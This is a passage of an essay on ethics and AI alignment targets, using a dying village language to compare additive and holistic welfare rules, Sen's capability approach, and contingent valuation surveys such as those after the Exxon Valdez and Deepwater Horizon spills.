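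A rule can also be additive and count something besides welfare. The target that adds a fixed term $h$ for a living language is a plain sum if we list the language as an item alongside the people, but not if households are the only items. Suppose the last two households have welfare 10 each, the language survives only if both keep it, and $h$ is 6. The score is 26 if both keep it and 20 otherwise. Listed by household, the target fails the same test as the two towns, because the scores for both and neither keeping the language add up to $26+20$, while the scores for the two cases where only one keeps it add up to $20+20$. The table below treats people and languages as separate items.

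| | Counts only welfare | Counts something besides welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Additive** | Total utilitarianism, critical-level utilitarianism, prioritarianism | Total welfare plus a fixed term for each living language |
| **Not additive** | Average utilitarianism, variable value views, many egalitarian rules | The two-towns rule, Moore's view of punishment |

Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from total welfare for each person, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above $c$. Prioritarianism transforms each person's welfare before adding, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Average utilitarianism divides the total by the number of people. This doesn't change the ranking of options when the population is fixed, but it breaks separability when their populations differ in size. Variable value views lie between the total and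 the average, giving less weight to additional lives as the population grows.

The distinction matters because people sometimes treat an objection to adding up welfare as an argument for counting culture. Somebody who rejects utilitarian sums because they ignore inequality may still think that an equally happy world without the language is just as good. The conflict with the Pareto principle that Kaplow and Shavell found arises from counting something besides individual welfare, so it affects both the fixed language term and the two-towns rule, even though only one of them is additive.

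### What the ancient Egyptians have to do with it

The main argument for separability is that our decisions shouldn't depend on people whom they can't affect. The usual example is ancient Egypt. Suppose ten people are alive, each with a welfare of 8, and a couple could have a child whose welfare would be 7. Ninety people once lived in Egypt. If they had a welfare of 3 each, the average for everyone who has ever lived is 3.5, and the child would raise it. If they had a welfare of 9 each, the average is 8.9, and the child would lower it. An average utilitarian couple would therefore need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to have a child, which seems absurd. A total utilitarian couple wouldn't, because the child adds 7 to the total in either case.

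An obvious reply is to average only over people our choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better. It can also make two people with the same theory and the same information work against each other. In their example, two people choose in turn, and each cares about the average welfare of lives still to come when they choose. The first can create one early life with welfare 0 or one later life with welfare −1. The second can then create three lives with welfare 5 each or one life with welfare 6.

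If Alice creates the early life, it is over by the time Bob's choice takes effect, so he leaves it out of his average and picks the single life at 6. The average for Alice is then 3. If she creates the later life at −1, Bob has to include it, and he picks the three lives at 5 because they give an average of 3.5, while the single life would give 2.5. Alice therefore prefers to create the worse life. Both would have preferred the early life followed by the three lives at 5 to this outcome, since it averages 3.75 for Alice and 5 for Bob.

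Ignoring the past is an even worse option for people who value traditions, since a tradition's past is often much of what they value. A better reply for them is that the value of a history depends partly on how its events are ordered. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, begins by asking whether the value of a life is simply the sum of the values of its days. Imagine two lives made of the same days in opposite orders, one rising from misery to contentment and the other declining. Many people think the rising life is better. If they are right, what a day contributes to a life depends on the days around it, including earlier ones that nobody can change. A holist can say that the history of a people is similar, so the value of the last decade in which villagers speak a two-thousand-year-old language depends partly on the centuries before it.

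One weakness of the analogy is that a civilization's history, unlike a life, has no single person living it for whom its shape can be good or bad. A welfarist can count the shape of a life as part of that person's welfare. The example of the two lives therefore shows that a sum over time can miss something, but not that the missing thing can exist without belonging to anybody.

Still, the Egyptian objection is less damaging to the holist than to the average utilitarian. It seems absurd for the happiness of ancient Egyptians to determine whether a couple should have a child, but not for facts about the past to affect whether a language is worth keeping. If the villagers learned that emigrants had taken the language to another valley, where thousands still speak it, the loss in the village would reasonably seem smaller. It would be more awkward for the holist if archaeologists found that the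 language was five hundred years older than anyone had thought. A holist who values long histories might then have to say that the parents had a stronger reason to teach it. Some holists would accept that, but it seems rather like the Egyptian case.

### When the rest of the world is very large

In practice, some rules that aren't additive behave almost as if they were. Suppose $N$ beings with average welfare $c$ exist whatever we do, and an option adds $n$ people whose welfare totals $T$. The overall average is

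$$\frac{Nc+T}{N+n} = c + \frac{T-nc}{N+n}$$

When $N$ is very large, the denominator on the right is nearly the same for every option, so the ranking depends on $T-nc$. This is the formula for critical-level utilitarianism, with the background population's average welfare as the critical level.

One of Tarsney and Thomas's cases shows how much difference a background population can make. Ten billion people have a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Under average utilitarianism, without a background population, raising the existing people is better however many new ones we could create. With ten billion new people, the averages are 2 and 1.25. Now add a background of 100 billion beings whose average welfare is 0. The averages become about 0.18 and 0.21, so creating the new people is better. In this example,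 the ranking changes once the background exceeds 30 billion.

Real backgrounds may be far larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that around 100 billion humans have ever lived. They also estimate that about $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ wild mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming 100 billion alive at a time and a tenth of them replaced each year. Because a mouse might count for less than a person, they also weight each animal by its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons. Treating all the mammals as mice, this gives about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ human equivalents, thousands of times the present human population. They acknowledge that these figures don't prove that the background is large enough in every real choice.

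Tarsney and Thomas also show that variable value views approach critical-level utilitarianism and that several egalitarian rules approach prioritarianism. In the three villagers example, a large, unchanging background population would leave the third villager with almost no influence on the ranking, because nearly all the gaps would involve people in the background. One rule gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight given to the next worse-off person. Under this rule, with a suitable background population, adding excellent lives can make the world worse if enough slightly better lives already exist, a result they say "seems crazy".

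These results don't remove the Egyptology objection. The background population's average welfare sets the critical level, so an average utilitarian still has to estimate how well long-dead animals fared. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that this average may be slightly below zero if small animals dominate, but could be almost anything if most of the universe's inhabitants belong to alien civilizations.

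The mathematics doesn't require the units to be people or the values to be welfare, as Tarsney and Thomas note, so it can apply to some holistic goods. Suppose $a$ towns follow tradition A, $b$ towns follow tradition B, and the value of variety is

$$\frac{12ab}{a+b}$$

This gives 6 for one town of each kind and 0 for two matching towns, as before. Suppose the two towns are in a world where 900 others follow A and 100 follow B. They then add 20.24 to the total score if both follow A, 29.83 if they differ, and 39.40 if both follow B. The sum for the two matching cases, which was 40, is now 59.64, and the sum for the two mixed cases, which was 52, is now 59.66. Because these sums are nearly equal, each town can again be given its own approximate value, about 10.1 for following A and 19.7 for following B. Each town should therefore follow B, the rarer tradition, whatever the other does.

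So when variety depends on proportions across a very large number of communities, a sum that includes a bonus for rare traditions can approximate it well. A sum of welfare alone would miss the bonus, since welfare is 10 in every town. The survival of a particular language is different because it depends on whether anyone speaks the language, not on what share of the world does. If plenty of people elsewhere speak it, the village's choice doesn't determine whether it survives. But if only two households still speak it, and both must keep speaking it for it to survive, then whether one household can keep it alive depends on the other, however many people, animals or aliens the universe contains.

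## Sen's case against judging by welfare alone

Additive and non-additive rules for welfare both start from a number for each person, which leaves out most of what happened to that person. The economist Amartya Sen compared moral theories by the information they exclude. If a theory excludes some fact, anyone who applies it must treat two situations alike when they differ only in that fact. A critic can therefore look for two such situations that seem to deserve different verdicts.

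In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) applied the method to rules for dividing income. In his main example, a disabled man gets half as much utility as another man from any given income. To put numbers on this, suppose there are 100 units of income to divide and the other man's utility is the square root of his income.

| Rule | Disabled man gets | Other man gets | What the rule ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
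| Maximize total utility | 20 | 80 | How badly off each man is overall |
| Put whoever has least utility first | 80 | 20 | How much other people lose, and how many of them lose |
| Share out basic goods equally | 50 | 50 | What each man can do with the goods |

A utilitarian gives the disabled man the least because he gets less out of each unit. A rule that puts the worst-off person first gives him the most, but it ranks utilities of (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1), regardless of whether the better-off person loses 1 or 7. The equal split follows from John Rawls's theory, in which the disability makes no difference because advantage is measured by "primary goods" that every rational person presumably wants, such as rights and income.

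Sen then supposes that the disabled man is so cheerful that his utility is as high as anyone's. In the numbers above, this adds about 3.5 to his utility whatever his income. The rule that favours the worst-off person now gives each man 50. The utilitarian rule still gives the disabled man 20, because his cheerfulness doesn't change what another unit of income would do for him. None of the rules gives him more than an equal share, although he still can't get about. Any claim he has to help with that must rest on something other than his utility or his goods.

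### The same numbers after redistribution and torture

Sen also used this method against welfarism, by which he meant judging states of the world only by people's utilities, understood as pleasure or fulfilled desires. Moulin (2002), in *Cardinal Welfarism*, calls welfarism "endstate justice at its best", because a welfarist compares the utilities people end up with and ignores the process that led to them.

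Sen's best-known example, from 1979, has a poor person and a rich one. The government can give the poor person some of what the rich one has. Or it can let the poor person, who is a sadist, torture the rich one. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, present the example with these utilities:

| State | Poor person | Rich person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$: no change | 40 | 100 | 140 |
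| $y$: redistribution of food | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| $z$: torture | 70 | 80 | 150 |

Redistribution raises both the total and the lower of the two utilities, so a welfarist who cares about either will rank $y$ above $x$. But $y$ and $z$ contain the same utilities, so the welfarist has to rank them equally, and therefore rank torture ($z$) above doing nothing ($x$). Sen concluded that utilities can't be all that matters.

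Blackorby and colleagues reply that people condemn torture because they know its effects, which they would have to ignore to accept the table. Victims suffer terribly, often for many years. The numbers imply that torturing someone can make up for not having enough to eat, and that losing some food is as bad for the rich person as being tortured. A government also couldn't permit this for one named person without changing the law more widely, which would be disastrous.

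Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, reports a similar defence by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who dismissed such examples as fantastic. Chang answers that a large enough hateful majority will gain more in total from persecuting a minority than the victims lose, however little each member gains, so the example doesn't need people with fantastically strong desires. This reply works well against anyone who adds up utilities, but a welfarist who gives strong priority to the worst off can still side with the victims.

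If Sen is right, the utility numbers leave out something important, which in this example is what one individual does to another and why. Chang cites Robert Goodin's remark that facts about why people want things are still facts about those people. Chang proposes excluding sadistic and racist satisfactions from the calculation. If we drop the 30 units that the poor person gains from torture, the utilities in $z$ are 40 and 80, so $z$ is worse than doing nothing. This remedy doesn't require a group or a culture to have any value of its own.

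The economist Ng (1990) suggests confining welfarism to the assessment of consequences. A welfarist could then say that torture is a wrong act even when its consequences are no worse than those of redistribution. Nobody could explain the loss of the village language this way, because the parents do nothing wrong. If the loss matters apart from their welfare, it must matter as a bad consequence.

Sen's example gives some help to the language's defenders, who would rank a world with the language above an equally happy one without it. Blackorby and colleagues hold that one state can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person, since otherwise we might recommend "empty gestures" that benefit nobody. The language's defenders reject this principle, and so does anyone who ranks redistribution above torture in the table, because neither person has a higher utility in $y$ than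 in $z$. Rejecting the principle therefore doesn't by itself make the defenders' position absurd. But unlike those who object to the torture, they cannot point to a victim.

The same gap appears in Sen's other examples of claims that don't rest on welfare. A woman may demand the same pay as the men in her job because she does the same work, whether or not lower pay would make her life worse. Her claim doesn't depend on her welfare, but it is still hers. Chang wants considerations of fairness to count only when they protect someone willing to invoke them, and in the village nobody would invoke them on behalf of the language.

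### Contentment after a loss

The cheerful disabled man shows that contentment can hide deprivation. In a passage that Blackorby and colleagues quote, Sen argues that deprivation can also cause contentment. He writes that people at the bottom of an unequal society adjust their desires to what is feasible, and that a battered slave or a hopeless destitute may have "the courage to desire little". Philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. An alignment target that used these preferences without correction would count the slave as having most of what he wanted.

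This description doesn't fit the village parents, even though their community has stopped missing its language, because they choose freely while both languages are available to their children. The description may fit many real communities much better. If schools punish children for speaking a language and employers turn its speakers away, parents who say they don't want it may only have stopped wanting what they couldn't have.

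The villagers' grandchildren are a harder case. They never had the chance to grow up speaking the language, so the fact that they don't miss it tells us little. But almost no one misses the many languages they never learned, and we don't usually think of this as deprivation. To show that the grandchildren are deprived, we would need a standard that doesn't come from their own wishes. Sen has one for the disabled man, since anyone can see that he can't get about. The grandchildren can't tell an old joke in the words that made it funny or read their great-grandmother's letters. This loss is real but much less obvious than his, because they can still talk, joke, work and take part in village life.

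Adaptation can also make people value the language more. A woman who never had the chance to learn another language may cherish her own partly for that reason. Anyone who discounts the grandchildren's indifference because of how they grew up should be ready to discount her attachment for the same reason.

Blackorby and colleagues respond to Sen by identifying welfare with what people would prefer if they were fully informed and perhaps autonomous. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out. Edelman and colleagues object that preferences don't determine what counts as full information, so whoever corrects them has to rely on a judgement from elsewhere. For the grandchildren, this judgement could decide the outcome. They may remain indifferent to the language if full information means knowing what linguists know about it. But if it includes knowing what it is like to have grown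 up speaking the language, they may be horrified at the thought of losing it, as most people would be if it were their mother tongue.

### What people are able to do

Sen proposes looking at what people can do instead of how they feel about it. *Functionings* are what a person does or is, such as moving about or being well nourished. A *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat more. Sen values such opportunities in themselves, which gives him a way to value liberty.

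This measure can register a loss that nobody minds. A child who grows up without the village language can't speak it, whether or not she ever wants to. A target built on capabilities would therefore count at least part of what disappears with the language.

How much losing a language would count depends on the weights given to different capabilities. Sen acknowledges that combining capabilities into an index is a serious problem, and that the weights must depend on a society's conventions about what is important. Suppose raising a child in the majority language gives her access to city jobs but leaves her unable to talk with people in the old language. If her village's conventions give the jobs a weight of 5 and the conversations a weight of 6, she is 1 worse off. If the next generation lowers the weight of the conversations to 2, the same upbringing leaves her 3 better off. The decline of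 a language could change the conventions by which people judge that decline, and it isn't clear which generation's conventions should apply.

Whatever the weights, the target is still a weighted sum over individuals, but it replaces each person's welfare with an index of what that person is able to do and be. Sen says that anyone who denies that utility alone measures well-being must reject welfarism, but this is because he defines welfarism in terms of utility. Blackorby and colleagues point out that if we can rank combinations of functionings and capabilities by how good they are for each person, we can use that ranking in a welfarist rule. They also concede that their case for welfarism would be much weaker without an account of well-being that covers every aspect of a good life. Capability gives a richer account of each person than utility does, but the target still evaluates only individuals,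 so it ranks the loss of the language as an improvement if every villager has a better set of capabilities on balance without it.

### Who holds the ability to speak a language?

Some writers on development argue that certain capabilities belong to groups rather than to their members. Language seems the ideal example, because a conversation requires more than one person.

Sen's 1979 list of basic capabilities includes the power to take part in the social life of the community, and he treats it as something that a person has. A person can't exercise this power alone either. Following this model, we could say that each speaker has the ability to converse but depends on other people for it. A simple measure shows that this accounts for a good deal. Suppose we measure each speaker's ability by how many other people he or she can talk to in the language. With $n$ speakers, the total is

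$$n(n-1)$$

This gives 6 for three speakers, 2 for two and 0 for one. When one of three speakers dies, the total falls by 4. Half of that is the dead person's ability to talk to two people, and the rest is the one conversation partner that each survivor has lost. Each person's score depends on the others, so adding up scores that ignore the other speakers would miss most of what happens as the language dies, but every part of the loss is still a loss to some individual.

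The ability to keep a language going for another generation is different, because no single household can do it, but the village can if enough households cooperate. It seems natural to say that the village has this ability and no villager does, just as an orchestra can perform a symphony that no player could perform alone. An ethical individualist can agree, because ethical individualism is a view about whose gains and losses ultimately matter. It is compatible with thinking that nearly all of people's abilities come from the groups they live in.

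So the dispute is about whether the village's ability should have weight of its own. Suppose a designer has already scored everything each person can do, including the conversations that depend on other speakers and the opportunities of people not yet born. If the designer then adds a score for the village's ability to pass on its language, they either count some losses twice or count a value that isn't a gain to any person. Counting such a value would add a holistic term and bring back the conflict with the Pareto principle. Nobody can speak a language alone, but that doesn't show that any such value is left to count.

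Recording what groups can do is still useful in practice. A researcher who interviews households one at a time may wrongly conclude that nobody can raise a child in the old language any more, when a shared nursery might make it possible for everyone. A full list of individual capabilities would include this option, but the researcher can miss it, as can an AI that extrapolates each parent separately.

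The designers of AI assistants could make the same mistake. Edelman and colleagues cite Sen when they reject people's choices as a measure of benefit. Someone might put a career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure, and a system that only sees the choice can't tell which. Collective goals can also get lost. In their example, people debating schools in politics concentrate on test scores and never express a shared goal such as educating creative citizens. But recording a goal that people share is different from measuring what they can achieve together. If designers judged an assistant by each parent's capabilities, they might credit it for making good lessons available in both languages, even to parents who never used them. To credit it for helping households start a nursery, they would have to look at what several families could do jointly.

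Giving the village a capability of its own might also protect the language less than supporters of the idea expect. A capability is an opportunity, and people don't lose an opportunity by declining to use it. If the parents could have acted together to keep the language alive but preferred not to, the village had the capability and freely chose not to use it. The opportunity starts to disappear only as the last speakers grow old. Someone who wants people to go on speaking the language cares about a functioning, and has to explain why the village should achieve it when none of the villagers wants to.

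## Surveys that price what nobody experiences

Even if nobody in a village wants to keep speaking its language, people who have never heard it may want someone to speak it. If they would give something up for that, a sum of preferences can include the language, even though they would notice no benefit from it. Economists have tried for decades to measure such preferences, mainly for wild places and wildlife.

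### From nature's own sake to what people would pay

American environmentalists were long divided between followers of Gifford Pinchot, who wanted to manage natural resources for human use, and followers of John Muir, who wanted to protect nature for its own sake. Economists sided with Pinchot until John Krutilla published "Conservation Reconsidered" in 1967. According to Resources for the Future's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017), economists now remember the article mostly for its list of reasons why people value the environment, including that they may simply enjoy the existence of a unique landscape. Krutilla argued that wanting to keep a canyon as it is makes as much economic sense as wanting to dam it, since people give something up either way.

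Existence value is what people would pay for something to exist even if they never use or see it. Economists also call it non-use value or passive use value. The idea let economists count Muir's concern for wilderness, but on different grounds. Muir valued wilderness for its own sake, whereas its existence value depends entirely on how much people want it to exist. Anyone who hopes to include a language in an alignment target this way has to accept that the language, too, will count only as much as people want it to exist.

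Existence value is also hard to observe. An angler who drives three hours to a river shows what the river is worth to her, but a person who just likes knowing that the river is there buys nothing and goes nowhere. Contingent valuation surveys ask people what they would pay for a good that has no market. The method is called contingent because the answers depend on the scenario the interviewer describes. Carson (2012) reports in *Contingent Valuation* that researchers have done thousands of these studies in more than 130 countries, some of them on cultural goods.

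### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The state wanted to put a dollar value on the loss to Americans who would never go there. In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe the survey they used to estimate it.

The *scenario* took up almost half of a 40-minute interview. Interviewers showed people maps and photographs, though none of oiled birds. They said that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no species was in danger of extinction, and that the bird populations would recover within three to five years. They then described a plan for two Coast Guard ships to escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, which they said would prevent another such spill.

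The *payment vehicle* is the way people would pay, here a one-time federal tax. The *bid* was the cost to each household, one of four amounts assigned at random, and each person said whether they would vote for the plan at that cost. At \$10, 67% voted for it. The share fell to 52% at \$30, 51% at \$60 and 34% at \$120. The researchers used a yes-or-no vote because a person who believes that their answer might matter, and that the government could make everyone pay, cannot gain by lying.

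Each person then voted again on a higher or lower amount. From the two votes, the researchers estimated how many households would pay at most a sum in each range. To get a cautious average, they counted every household at the bottom of its range:

| Most the household would pay | Share of households | Counted as | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$0 to \$5 | 28.6% | \$0 | \$0 |
| \$5 to \$10 | 2.9% | \$5 | \$0.15 |
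| \$10 to \$30 | 15.0% | \$10 | \$1.50 |
| \$30 to \$60 | 15.7% | \$30 | \$4.71 |
| \$60 to \$120 | 15.7% | \$60 | \$9.42 |
| \$120 to \$250 | 13.2% | \$120 | \$15.84 |
| More than \$250 | 8.8% | \$250 | \$22.00 |

The last column adds up to about \$53.60. Multiplying that by roughly 91 million English-speaking households gives a national total of \$4.87 billion. The original report used the median household's figure of about \$30, which gives \$2.8 billion. A curve fitted to the same answers has an average of about \$79, which gives \$7.19 billion.

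These totals differ because only the average takes account of how much people care, which matters to anyone designing a target. The median is the highest tax that half of the households would vote for, as in a referendum, so it would stay the same if the keenest households were willing to pay ten times as much. The 8.8% of households that would pay more than \$250 account for two-fifths of the average.

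Carson cites another economic estimate, which values the lost recreation in the Sound at about \$4 million. If his team's figure is even roughly right, nearly all of the measurable loss fell on people whose lives the spill hardly affected. Exxon later settled with the governments for \$1 billion, in addition to the more than \$2 billion it spent on cleanup and restoration.

### Birds, rescue equipment and moral satisfaction

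Exxon had meanwhile hired researchers to examine the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked separate groups of shoppers what they would pay to prevent oil from killing 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, a range chosen to match real spills. The three groups offered about the same amount. Taken literally, their answers made each bird worth about a hundred times more when 2,000 were at risk than when 200,000 were.

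Carson replies that the survey also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. He thinks many professional ecologists would have seen little difference between these shares too. When another economist repeated the survey in the same kind of setting with losses of 1% and 10% of the population, people offered considerably more to prevent the larger loss.

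If Carson is right, the shoppers' answers were sensible because they cared about the bird population as a whole and didn't count birds, just as someone may care about a language without counting conversations. It would also mean that people can have preferences about a whole that are not the sum of their preferences about its parts. An alignment target can include these preferences as long as people are asked about the whole.

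His reply works less well for a Canadian study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch. Bishop (2018) reconstructs the study in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*. Kahneman and Knetsch telephoned three groups of people around Vancouver. The first group valued a broad package of environmental services, then said how much of that amount was for disaster preparedness, and how much of the disaster preparedness amount was for rescue equipment and personnel. The second group started with disaster preparedness, and the third valued only rescue equipment and personnel.

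| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad package, including wilderness, air and water quality | \$136 | – | – |
| Disaster preparedness | \$29 | \$152 | – |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | \$14 | \$75 | \$123 |

Rescue equipment was worth \$123 by itself and \$14 as part of the package. People would pay \$123 for rescue equipment alone and only \$13 more to have wilderness, clean air and clean water as well. Critics call this an *embedding effect*. Carson notes that economic theory predicts some of it, since people who have already paid for one good have less money left and may have less need of a similar one. But rescue equipment is no substitute for clean water, and few of these households can have had only \$13 left to spend.

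Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction. Contributing to a good cause produces a warm glow, and a small cause produces about as much of it as a large one. According to Bishop, later writers have used "warm glow" to mean two things. The economist James Andreoni, who popularized the phrase, meant the benefit people get from personally giving. Critics of contingent valuation often mean the pleasant feeling of supporting the environment in a survey, where doing so costs nothing.

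Bishop thinks there is little evidence that the free kind explains embedding, and argues that studies should count the kind that people would really pay for. He uses donations to protect grizzly bears to separate a donor's motives, and the same reasoning applies to a language school. Suppose a woman would give \$20 to the school, \$12 for the extra lessons and \$8 for the satisfaction of giving. If another donor would have given the \$20 had she not, her gift buys no extra lessons, but it is still worth \$8 to her.

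An economist measuring her welfare should count the full \$20, as Bishop says, but only \$12 of it concerns the language. If a target counted the other \$8 as support for the language, it would credit a fund with helping the language even if the fund collected donations and taught nobody, so that only the donors benefited.

Warm glow may not be the right explanation anyway. Baron and Greene (1996) ran eleven experiments for *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, and the results generally didn't fit warm glow, or the ideas that people treat the task as a contribution or have a fixed budget for each kind of good. They favour prominence as the explanation, meaning roughly that people answer mainly according to the kind of good and pay little attention to its amount.

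### A panel's rules and a second oil spill

The dispute led the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to appoint an expert panel, co-chaired by Kenneth Arrow, who had proved the theorem about voting rules. In 1993 the panel concluded that well-conducted surveys could give courts a starting point for assessing damages, even for goods that people never use. It recommended in-person interviews with a random sample, an accurate description of the plan, a yes-or-no vote on it, cautious design choices, and checks that people had understood. Most of these recommendations followed the Exxon Valdez survey. The panel also recommended a *scope test*, in which separate groups value a smaller and a larger version of the same good, and the larger version should receive the higher value.

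In 2010 a well under BP's Deepwater Horizon rig released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Economists working for the public trustees of the Gulf's natural resources spent more than three years designing a survey, interviewed 3,656 American adults, and published the results in 2017. Everyone in the sample heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, and half also heard about dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. Each person voted on whether to pay a one-time tax for a plan to prevent another such spill.

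| One-time tax | In favour, shorter list | In favour, longer list |
|---|---|---|
| \$15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| \$65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| \$135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| \$265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| \$435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Support fell as the tax rose, but it was higher for the longer list at every tax level. The cautious average was \$136 for the shorter list and \$153 for the longer one, so the survey passed its scope test. Multiplying \$153 by 112.6 million households gives \$17.2 billion. It is harder to judge whether the \$17 difference is a believable price for the dolphins, corals, snails, fish and turtles together. It might be, if most people mainly wanted to prevent a disaster in the Gulf and the shorter list already gave them that.

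The people who accepted the highest tax account for about four-fifths of the \$153. In *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation*, Parsons and Myers use the term "fat tails" for cases where many people still vote yes at the highest amounts. Researchers then have an uncomfortable amount of influence over the total, because they choose the highest amount to ask about. If this survey had stopped at \$265, the same calculation would have produced an average of about \$105.

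It also means that adding up what people would pay can give a different result from a vote. A plan that cost \$100 per household would have passed a cost-benefit test easily, since the average household would pay at least \$153. But under half of the sample would vote for a tax of even \$65, so a majority would have rejected the plan if everyone had to pay the same. An AI would therefore go ahead with the plan if its target were based on total willingness to pay, but not if it followed the median voter.

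### Hopeless, or better than nothing

The economist Jerry Hausman thinks none of this has fixed the method's problems. His article *Contingent Valuation* (Hausman 2012), which has the same main title as Carson's, lists three long-standing ones. People overstate what they would pay when the payment is hypothetical. They demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. And their answers are too similar for goods of very different sizes. He suspects that many respondents have no stable preference and are "inventing their answers on the fly".

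Hausman's preferred check is an adding-up test. One group says what it would pay to protect Prince William Sound. A second group is told that Prince William Sound is already safe, and says what it would pay to protect a fictional place he calls Prince Andrew Sound. A third group says what it would pay to protect both. If people have consistent preferences, the first two answers should add up to the third. Hausman expects all three to be about the same.

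Carson accepts the logic of the test but says people also fail it with ordinary goods, as students did with coffee and pizza in one experiment. This is a fair defence of surveys against economists who trust markets, but it is less reassuring for alignment. If people's choices between familiar things don't add up, collecting their preferences in some other way won't make them consistent.

The evidence that people overstate what they would pay depends on what they believe their answers will do. Carson cites a review of experiments in which people offered more when they knew the question was purely hypothetical than when they had to pay, with a median ratio of about 1.35. He argues that such experiments reveal little about surveys in which people think their votes might lead to a real tax. Poe and Vossler (2009), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, describe this focus on consequences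 as a new paradigm for hypothetical bias.

Carson and three co-authors also compared surveys with what people actually did, using 616 comparisons from 83 studies. On average, the survey values were 0.89 times the values estimated from behaviour, so people didn't generally exaggerate. However, such comparisons are possible only for goods that affect behaviour, such as fishing sites, which rules out pure existence value. The nearest thing to a check on that is a few real ballots on proposals much like those in surveys. Carson says the surveys predicted those votes well, but the ballots usually concerned places that some voters also used.

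Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious*, accuse Hausman of reviewing the evidence selectively. They claim that the debate is still going on, not that they have settled it in the method's favour. That seems right about the numbers. The surveys are good evidence that many people would give up some money for things they will never see, but much weaker evidence of how much they would give up.

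Hausman would rather have no number and leave the decision to Congress or to trustees who work out what restoration requires. Carson answers that leaving a good out of a cost-benefit analysis gives it a value of zero, while a regulation that forbids all damage gives it unlimited value. Likewise, an alignment target with no entry for languages values them at zero, while a rule that no gain may justify ending a language would give them unlimited value.

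### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff raises a different objection, which would apply even if every survey passed every test. He distinguishes what people want for themselves as consumers from what they judge, as citizens, to be right for the community. Someone who votes to protect the Sound may be judging that a decent country doesn't let this happen to its coast. It would be a mistake to treat that judgement as a benefit to the voter and add it to other people's benefits, much as it would be to ask jurors what they would pay for a conviction and add up the bids.

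The Exxon Valdez survey offers him some support. About 18% of the sample volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the escort ships. According to the researchers' statistical model, these people would pay about 70% less than otherwise similar people. They were probably judging who ought to pay, since it is hard to believe that they cared 70% less about the Sound. Adjusting for these protests raises the median from \$30 to \$37.

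Other evidence suggests that people are expressing an attitude rather than stating a price. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, the average amounts people offered to pay for 16 public issues closely followed simple ratings of each threat's importance. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* found that a psychological model of moral obligation explained what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. Most surveys now use taxes, so moral obligation may affect them less, but voting on a tax is also something people do as citizens.

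Carson would say that the motive doesn't matter. A person who would give up \$30 for the Sound has made a trade-off, and economists don't ask why people buy bread. This is a good answer for a target that satisfies preferences, because a preference can be about anything. It fails for a target that adds up welfare, because on Barrett's account a vote cast for nobody's sake in particular has no bearing on the voter's welfare. A vote cast for someone else's sake can also make the total count the same benefit twice. This happens if a grandmother pays for language lessons only because her granddaughter enjoys them, and the survey also records what the lessons are worth to the granddaughter.

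Sagoff's distinction affects how to combine the answers as well as whether to include them. If ten people each get \$5 of benefit from a bridge, the total benefit is \$50. But if ten people each measure the bridge and find that it is 5 metres wide, we should average their measurements, not add them. Answers that people give as citizens are more like these measurements. If a hundred million citizens agree that a language is worth saving, we may be more confident that it is than if a million did, but that doesn't make the language a hundred times more valuable. A survey that multiplies its average by the number of households treats every answer as a benefit.

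### The village language in the sum

Suppose a survey in a country of 100 million households found that the average household would pay 50 cents to keep the village language alive, for a total of \$50 million. If keeping it costs 300 villagers the equivalent of \$20,000 each in lost opportunities, or \$6 million altogether, the sum now favours keeping it. This requires no holistic term and does not conflict with the Pareto principle, because the distant households would be worse off by their own preferences if the language died. They could even pay the villagers enough to make keeping it attractive. But the survey only shows that they could pay. Unless someone collects the money for the villagers, the villagers bear the cost of giving the distant households what they want.

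The total also depends on who counts as the public. In a country of a million households with the same average, it would be \$500,000, and the language would lose, even though it is the same language. The survey measures the present public's concern for the language, multiplied by the size of that public.

People's concern for a good can most easily diverge from its value when the quantity changes. Suppose a household would pay \$30 to save one language and, if asked about 3,000 languages instead, would still pay \$30 to save them all. A designer who added up separate surveys for each language would conclude that the household would pay \$90,000, while one who asked about all 3,000 at once would get one cent per language. Carson advises asking about whatever bundle the policy would actually provide. That works for a single government decision, but an AI that deals with one village after another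 makes a long series of decisions, and their order could determine which languages it considers worth saving.

Perhaps the answers don't rise because people don't want more. Carson suggests listening with an open mind when respondents indicate that the amount doesn't matter to them. They may want the world to contain some small languages without minding how many. An AI that served them faithfully could then let most of those languages disappear. People who believe each language has its own value would say this fails to register the good, but the preferences alone would give no reason to correct it.

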